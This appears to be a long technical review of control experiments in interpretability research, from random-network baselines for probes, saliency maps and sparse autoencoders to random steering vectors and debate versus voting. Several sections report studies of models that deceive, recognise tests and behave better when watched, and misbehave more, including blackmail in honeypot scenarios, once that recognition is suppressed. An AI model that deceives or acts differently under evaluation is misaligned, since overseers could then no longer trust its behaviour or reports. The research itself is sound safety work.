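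The same results also show a weakness in the method. The identical probe's accuracy on the control task differed by about 10 points between the two cases, so control-task accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the related objection that control tasks assume a network's representations contribute nothing when the labels are random. In that paper's experiments, control tasks ranked one method as the least selective, although other tests had shown it to be the most selective.

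Some controls are harder to pass than others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task that involves tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes stayed at 50% and the real ones reached at least 99.97%. That is reassuring, but shuffled labels contain no rule that a probe could apply to a new sequence. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because each word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tags and apply them to new sentences.

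*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids labels in training altogether by using random-reward training as the probe.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation calculates this too, but discards negative values while working back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.

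Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

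A second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. If a saliency map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

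Some methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies a gradient-based quantity by the image itself. But the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with those in the original maps. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like those of guided backpropagation.

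Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task confounds this test. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, but a random one may too, so even a perfect saliency method could produce the same map for both.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ between the two networks being compared. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. It also passed a test using digits with an added shape, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

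This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but doubts about the method remain. Ordinary gradient maps did change on the original tasks, so the choice of task can't fully explain guided backpropagation's failure there. The method seems to respond to the network on some tasks and mostly to the image on others, and a user who doesn't already know the right map can't tell which is happening. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that the method, the model and the task have to be judged together. Yona and Greenfeld worry that a careful version of the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried passed it.

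### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic growth". The model then sees passages with some words marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the marks show where the feature was active. More accurate judgments give the feature a higher interpretability score.

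Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated this score for SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully re-randomised | All weights become random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
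| Re-randomised except embeddings | As above, but the model keeps its trained representations of individual words |
| Step 0 | The model has the weights it had before training began |
| Control | The model keeps its trained weights, but each occurrence of a word gets fresh random noise as its representation |

The trained and randomised models had close interpretability scores, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations followed a similar pattern. The match was closest for the larger models. The smallest randomised models scored noticeably lower than their trained versions, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores differ between trained and random single-layer transformers.

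The control helps explain the match. Its weights are trained, but a word no longer has a consistent representation in it, and the scores collapse. In the random models, every occurrence of a word starts with the same list of numbers. Any given word is absent from most passages, so the input is already sparse in the way an SAE needs. The SAE can therefore recover individual words from a random network, and a feature for a single word is easy to explain.

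One feature from a fully re-randomised model responded to the string "Stark". It was active in passages about a lighting designer at Stark Raving Solutions, the superhero Tony Stark, and Starkville. Other features from random models responded to "Christian" or "tasks".

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature across words. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word i, then

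entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and a feature spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

The control's features also had high entropy, but they responded to many unrelated words and had poor explanations, so entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction. Only the trained models produced features that were active on many different words and still had accurate explanations. The average score doesn't reveal these features because it counts a feature for "Stark" as highly as one for economic development.

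The researchers also trained much smaller SAEs on the model with 1 billion parameters, allowing only 4 active features at a time instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail to find what a model has learned. They cite chess experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input, which would explain why SAEs find less structure in a random network.

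### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model as it was. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. If training finds meaningful features, an SAE whose directions are random should do much worse than a fully trained one.

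They first tried SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs reconstructed 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

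The experiment on real activations, taken from the middle of the language model Gemma-2-2B, used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so chance largely determines what activates each feature. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows average results over three seeds for one popular SAE design.

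| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best predicts a property such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test copies features from one word to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

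Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary figures, the baselines score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAEs on both. But those two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across all their models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence of equality.

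The editing scores also make the frozen decoder look closer to the fully trained SAE than it is. The score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its average is about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen decoder explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test therefore barely separates a trained SAE from a useless one on that model. On Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above the level of an edit that does nothing, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it.

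The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are less random than they may seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which can be changed freely during training. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise a decoder direction's similarity to a true feature from 0.02 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. Their calculation is correct, but a direction may be useful without matching a feature that closely.

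Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection in a follow-up test. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the soft-frozen SAE still scored 0.681 on editing and 0.637 on probing. It is safer to conclude that scores on these benchmarks depend partly on learning but can't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. The researchers likewise describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations and not a verdict on SAEs.

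### Matching algorithms to random networks

Probes and SAEs show what information a network contains. Researchers use causal methods to try to find which algorithm it follows. They change the network's activations and check whether its output changes as it would if the network followed a given algorithm.

Suppose a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers think it uses a two-step algorithm. The algorithm compares two key words, such as "dog" and "animal", then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. To test this, they run the model on one pair of sentences with a negation and one without, then copy the part of the activations thought to store the negation from the first run to the second. If the model follows the algorithm, its answer in the second run should flip. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the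 share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

The researchers first have to find which part of the activations corresponds to each step of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation of the activations that gives each step its own set of dimensions. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

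Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the map, researchers can map any network onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, work out the algorithm's answer, and choose new activations that make the network give that answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

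In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. When flexible maps were used to align them with an algorithm for this task, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The smallest trained Pythia models also aligned with the algorithm, although they can't do the task. But the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on.

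Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps can miss real structure, while maps flexible enough to capture it can find whatever researchers look for.

The linear version has done better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a replication published on a personal blog, applied it to a BERT language model trained on the negation task. Accuracy reached 0.952 on the trained model and at most 0.393 on a model with random weights. When the author kept the trained model but shuffled the predicted answers, accuracy was 0.507, about chance.

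These results support the linear method for this model and task. However, the author acknowledges that the wrong algorithms were obviously wrong, so the test doesn't show that the method can reject a plausible but wrong algorithm. When only the classifier and top layer were randomised, the model could no longer do the task, but alignment accuracy was still 0.682. In the original experiments by Geiger and colleagues, accuracy on a random network rose to 0.64 when its hidden layer was very wide.

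### Random networks as a statistical baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to their emotions. The researchers had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents results on random networks as the same kind of warning. In its example, the activations of a randomly initialised BERT correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with some success.

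Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations in this example. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against random networks instead of chance.

A simple version of such a test would run the same analysis on the trained network and on N random ones. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

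p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 random networks matches the trained one, p is 0.01. Comparing against random networks also changes the effect size. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment on parts of speech, the trained model beat the most-common-tag baseline by 6.8 points but the random network by only 3.0. The paper reports that applying its version of the test to probing eliminates some false discoveries and makes many effects much smaller.

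Researchers can also keep the trained word representations and randomise everything above them to see what the later layers add, or use a partly trained copy to see when in training a result appears. The choice of baseline matters, because Heap and colleagues' re-randomised models, which kept the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more closely than the models at step 0 of training did.

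The proposal requires more than beating a random network, which is easy. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, so researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Several incompatible explanations may still fit equally well. This can happen because the data don't single out one explanation, as when many different probes are equally accurate, or because the network has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour on its own. More data won't necessarily fix either problem, but stricter limits on the explanation help with the first, and better-targeted interventions help with the second.

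If an untrained network scores as high as a trained one, a high score alone doesn't show that training produced what the method found. The trained network may still have learned something, and the two networks may hold different information or hold it in different forms. Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained networks scored similarly when the probe had plenty of training data, but very differently when it had little. Heap and colleagues found features in trained and untrained networks that had similar scores but different content.

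If a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, that shows training made some information easier to extract. The network may still never use that information, because a probe only detects what a network encodes.

### Probes for truth and for tests

Some probes have a direct safety purpose. A probe that detected when a model believes its own statement is false could expose lies, and one that detected when a model thinks it is being tested could show whether its good behaviour is genuine. People may not know the answers to the hardest questions, so a truth probe may have to work without labels.

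Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, tries to do this. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trains a probe to give each a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p and q, the training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. True and false statements have these properties, so the hope is that the probe will find truth.

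Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to assign probabilities p and q to the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. Its loss has two terms, and both are zero whenever one probability is 1 and the other is 0. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can achieve this by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could set p to 1 and q to 0 when the question contains a certain word, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss can't distinguish this probe from one that tracks truth. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to film reviews, the method tended to find the added word instead of the review's sentiment. When they added a character's opinion, it could find that opinion instead.

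The probe had found a confound, a prominent feature of the prompt that satisfied the formula just as well as truth did. A control task would not have caught this error, because the probe had no labels to memorise.

Probes trained with labels can score well by detecting something other than the intended property. Suppose a probe distinguishes test prompts from real use with 98% accuracy. If the test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and the real ones are mostly casual requests, the probe may only have learned to spot lettered options. Likewise, a deception probe trained on models that were told to lie may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

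Testing a probe on a random network can help show when it is detecting format rather than awareness. A random network also preserves the lettered options, so a probe on it would probably score well too. If it did, the researchers would know that 98% is no evidence of awareness. But a lower score on the random network would not show that the original probe detects awareness, because training may make the format easier to read.

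A more direct check would vary format and purpose separately. The researchers would add real requests that contain lettered options, and test prompts written as casual requests. A probe that detects tests should stay near 98% accuracy on these, while one that detects the format should get nearly all of them wrong. Passing this check would show only that the probe can tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the model's activations. To show that the model recognises a test and acts on it, researchers would also have to change those activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

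## Random directions, random locations and withheld inputs

Researchers can change a trained model's activations while it runs, usually targeting a concept, such as honesty, or the part of the network where they think the model stores something. The model's behaviour may then change because they chose the right target, or because any disturbance of that size would have changed it. Repeating the experiment with a random direction or location can help tell these explanations apart. A related placebo test withholds an input that a method supposedly depends on.

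### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a simple recipe. The researchers give a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, and record the activations at one layer. They also record the average activations for 100 unrelated nouns, and subtract this average to get the vector v. Later, while the model works on a different prompt, they add the vector at the same layer:

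new activations = old activations + α × v

The setting α controls the strength. For most experiments on Gemma3-27B, α was 4 and the vectors had an average length (L2 norm) of 4,664.

A push that large might disrupt the model whatever its direction, so the usual control is a vector of the same length that points in a random direction, added at the same layer with the same α. A shorter vector would disturb the model less, and the real vector would then look special only because it was longer. The random vector is also very unlikely to contain the concept by accident, because random directions barely overlap in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional space.

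### Whether models notice an injected concept

Experiments on introspection depend heavily on this control. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injects concept vectors into models to test whether they notice. If models notice the injection, their reports about themselves may deserve some trust, but a model might also say that something is odd whenever its activations are badly disturbed.

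*Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how much injecting a concept raised the probability that a model answers yes when asked about an injection. The researchers repeated the test under 16 prompting conditions, injecting random noise of the same length instead. The noise had little effect in 15 of them, but in the other it raised the probability by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for real concepts.

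*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models to do a harder task, reporting the position of the injection. With random vectors, a Qwen model named the right position in 0.84% of trials, a Llama model in 6.71% and a Gemma model in 0%, all far less often than with concept vectors. The models also reported an injection no more often with random vectors than with no injection at all. With 180,000 trials per model, chance can't explain these results.

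In both studies, the control supported the conclusion that models respond to what the researchers inject and not just to the size of the disturbance. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction that affects how often a model declines to answer. Random directions produced no clear systematic change, although the researchers ran that control only once.

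### When random vectors change the score too

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tried to reduce deception by subtracting directions associated with it. One direction came from cases where a model was instructed to deceive, and another came from cases where it deceived spontaneously. The table shows the fabrication score on prompts that led to spontaneous deception, for the directions taken from the prompt.

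| Steering strength | "Instructed" direction | "Spontaneous" direction | Range of six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.2 | – |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.5–7.0 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| −1.5 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 3.1–11.8 |

At the weakest setting, both directions lowered fabrication far more than any random vector did, but at the strongest setting, both were within the random range. An experimenter who tested only the strongest setting could have credited the "instructed" direction with cutting fabrication from 6.2 to 3.7, even though one of six random directions cut it slightly more. For omission, a second kind of deception, the same direction at the same strength lowered the score from 49.7 to 14.2, while the random vectors gave scores from 40.2 to 63.8. The random vectors therefore have to be tested on the same outcome and at the same strength as the direction being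 studied, as well as having the same length.

With only six random directions, the formula for comparing a trained network with N random ones gives a p of at least 1/7, or 0.14, even if the real direction beats them all. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses eight random directions but gets a stricter test from the spread of their effects. It counts an effect only if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from their average. If random effects follow a normal distribution, a ninth random direction would pass less than 1% of the time.

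A reader who replicated *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the steering vector raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33. One random vector raised it to 24, so 5 of the 14 points appeared without any content about automated grading. The agreeableness result is more convincing, because the score fell from 77 to 62 with the real vector but was 78 with the random one. The reader called the work rushed, and a single random vector doesn't show how much the scores vary between random vectors.

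### Suppressing the recognition of a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, then looked at its behaviour in longer audits and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

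gentic.news reports that in a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5, vectors unrelated to evaluation, such as one about placement on a shelf, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. This makes it harder to conclude that the good behaviour of the model in the original experiment depended partly on recognising tests.

So a change in GLM-5's blackmail behaviour after steering is not evidence that evaluation awareness caused the change. Evaluation awareness may still matter in GLM-5, and the result may not carry over to Claude. The shelf vector also isn't a pure placebo, because it comes from real text and may have its own effects on a model's behaviour, much as atropine did in the psychiatric trials.

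### Three kinds of control vector

A completely random vector has the opposite weakness. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a push along the others may have little effect on later layers. A real concept vector could then outperform a random vector simply because it points in a direction the network uses.

*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with three kinds of control. One is an ordinary random direction, which matches only the steering vector's scale. Another is a random direction within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most, so it lies in a part of activation space that the network uses.

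For the third control, suppose the steering vector is the average of ten differences, each between the activations for an honest answer and a dishonest one. Each difference has a 50% chance of being reversed before the average is taken. This keeps the same texts and calculation but removes the consistent link with honesty, so *SteerCheck* named it in advance as the strongest control.

Reversing the signs of some differences can leave the control partly aligned with the original vector. If ten differences are identical and three are reversed, the control is 0.4 times the original vector. This will happen often when there are few pairs, and a real effect may then look weaker than it is. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely each control aligns with the original.

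### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers who think they have found where a model stores a fact often edit that location and take a change in the model's answer as confirmation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

To locate facts they used causal tracing, a method by Meng and colleagues. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the activations that a few neighbouring layers had produced for the clean prompt. The tracing effect is the recovery:

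tracing effect = p(Seattle, noisy prompt with copied activations) − p(Seattle, noisy prompt)

If copying one group of layers brings the probability back to 0.6, those layers apparently carried most of the information about the city.

To edit facts, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, also by Meng and colleagues. It changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

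rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are large in the early layers. It scores 99% there, which looks like good evidence that the facts are in that region.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 changed them just as well. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

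Those percentages are less damning than they look, again because of the ceiling effect. If nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the poor scores at the last layer. But the conclusion doesn't rest on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

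Tracing helped most, by about 3 points, when the goal was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly. That goal has little practical use, but it is the one most like causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. A successful edit shows that information added at that layer can control the answer, but not that the layer originally stored the fact.

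They accept causal tracing as an answer to a different question, about which activations carry a fact while the model runs. It also helped researchers discover that the last word of the subject is a good place to edit. Their experiments cover simple facts in small models, so other kinds of knowledge might be easier to locate.

### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the random-location control on truthfulness, which has more obvious safety value. They started from inference-time intervention, a method for making a model more truthful by changing a few of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads.

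The method trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, then adds the difference to that head's activations as the model generates text. The score is the answers' truthfulness multiplied by their informativeness, so a model can't score well by giving noncommittal answers.

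Wang and Veitch repeated this 16 times, each time with 16 random heads. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) than the random ones, which often had no noticeable effect.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the probes and the vectors come from the same activations. Where a probe works badly, the difference between true and false is noisy, so the vector will be poor too. The random heads may have failed because the method produced bad vectors for them.

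Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location to make the comparison fair. They trained the edit to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, but let it change only the selected heads' output. Training at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training at all the heads, but training at the same random heads as before often worked just as well. Without the random heads for comparison, the result at the chosen heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

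They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 matched the best results. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If that rate held throughout the model, roughly 200 heads would each match the best results on their own, although a sample of 24 is too small to give a precise figure.

One could object that an optimised edit is powerful enough to install truthfulness instead of finding it. This is largely Wang and Veitch's point, since passing a test at one location isn't evidence about that location if nearly any other would pass too. Their edits are also not fully local. Each edit changes the output of only the chosen heads, but the strength of the change depends on the output of every head in the layer. A successful edit at one head therefore doesn't show that the head alone had the information needed to tell true from false.

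The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only assigns probabilities to prewritten answers. These heads may have more to do with the information stored in the model than with the text it generates. A developer who monitors only 16 heads for signs of dishonesty could miss a change elsewhere that makes the model dishonest.

### Describing activations without seeing them

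Some methods translate a model's activations into ordinary language by passing them to a second model, often a copy of the first, which answers questions about them. This could reveal information that the first model encodes but doesn't output. However, the second model may instead infer the first model's input from the activations, then answer using that input and its own knowledge.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this by withholding the activations. In a standard benchmark, the first model reads a text about, say, the United States, and the describing model has to name the country's currency from the first model's activations. In the control, the describing model got the original text instead. The table shows average accuracy over six such tasks for two methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation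 tuning (LIT), which trains the describing model for the job.

| What the describing model receives | Llama3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it produces an answer for every layer and gets credit if any of them is right.

LIT does use the activations. It was never given the text, so any information it had about the subject must have come through them. But the benchmark can't show whether the activations supplied anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues showed this by training another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama model given only these reconstructions also averaged 0.64.

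The researchers then built a test that can't be answered from the text alone. They invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the first model on their biographies. When the details fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled details, the describing model gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the first model had learned. With entirely made-up names and details, both methods scored zero on every question.

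A zero could also mean that the details weren't in the activations, since a model may not retrieve someone's favourite food until a question requires it. This objection applies less to the reverse experiment, in which the researchers taught the details to the describing model but not to the first one. An accurate description should then have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Part of that is probably guessing among a few familiar options, but the answers can't have come from the first model's knowledge.

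Li and colleagues still consider these methods promising. They tested only small models, mostly on factual questions. They propose using questions on which the two models disagree. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the other model's activations, it is probably reading them.

### Sham criticism

Language models often do better when they get feedback on an answer and try again. The content of the criticism may help, or the model may just benefit from another attempt. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) separated these two effects using graph colouring, a puzzle in which the solver colours a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. They tested GPT-4 on 100 graphs with 10 to 17 points each and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

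| Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer, no feedback | 16% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers and decides when to stop | 1% |
| A program checks each answer and says only whether it is right | about 40% |
| A program checks each answer and lists the errors | about 40% |
| GPT-4 writes the criticism, but a program decides when to stop | 40% |
| 15 independent answers, and a program picks out any correct one | 40% |

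The last four rows all include about 15 extra attempts and a program that identifies correct answers. The text of the criticism made no clear difference, even when GPT-4 wrote it and much of it was false. Without the program, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs but never recognised one as correct. It reported nonexistent errors in 39 of these colourings and kept going. The other came in the last round, so no later attempt could replace it.

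GPT-4 acted on the criticism. It changed the colours concerned 94% of the time when the program identified a real error, and just as often when the program wrongly flagged a correct pair of points. Recolouring one point can easily create a clash with another, which may be why following accurate advice didn't lead to more solutions.

With 100 graphs, the experiment could miss a benefit of several points. It also covers only one model from 2023 and one puzzle, in which each error message gives little information about the overall solution. An error message from a computer program may identify exactly what to fix, and a newer model may be much better at checking its own work. The experimental design therefore applies to other models and tasks more readily than the result does. To support a claim that self-criticism helps, an experiment needs to compare it with the same number of independent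 attempts, using the same outside check to choose which answer to keep.

### Debate or a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested three forms of debate against a vote on the first answers of five copies, without any debate, on seven tests.

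| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B, average (%) | Llama3.1-8B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Debate beat a single model but scored lower than the vote alone, by 3.1 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Qwen's gap comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote is still ahead when the arithmetic test is excluded.

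Voting can improve accuracy even when models don't exchange ideas. If five models each have a 60% chance of choosing the right answer from two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues describe each model's belief as a set of counts. Suppose a model has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with a probability of 0.6. It then hears five answers, counting its own, and adds them to its total. If the others have the same beliefs, it will on average hear 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones:

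(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

A single debate may move a model's belief towards or away from the truth, but the expected belief stays the same (it is a martingale). Consistent with this, the five models' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. On this account, debate can even make the vote less accurate, because models that have seen each other's answers tend to make the same mistakes. If all five end up copying one of them, the vote is only as accurate as that model, which is right 60% of the time.

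The proof assumes much of its conclusion, since its imaginary models respond only to the number of votes for each answer and ignore the reasoning behind them. A model that detected a flaw in another's argument would move towards the correct answer more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues show how much this could help by freezing any model's answer once it is correct, which raised Qwen's average to about 83% but requires knowing the right answers. A practical version, in which models sometimes adopt the majority answer from the previous round, raised the average for two rounds of debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote.

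Debate may do better when the participants differ. When Choi and colleagues assigned the models roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways for a group to settle on its answer and found that consensus rules worked better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8%, and voting rules on reasoning tasks, by 13.2%.

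In one of the seven tests, which concerned alignment directly, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Debate beat the vote on this test with both models, by up to 4.3 points with Llama. But every score was between 44% and 54%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the test can't show that either procedure works. These experiments also don't cover the form of debate that some alignment researchers propose for supervising advanced AI, in which two models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides.

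## How to design and read a sanity check

Researchers often run controls like these only after someone has published a gain. Planning them before the first training run takes less work, and a team that has committed to a control finds it harder to explain away a bad result.

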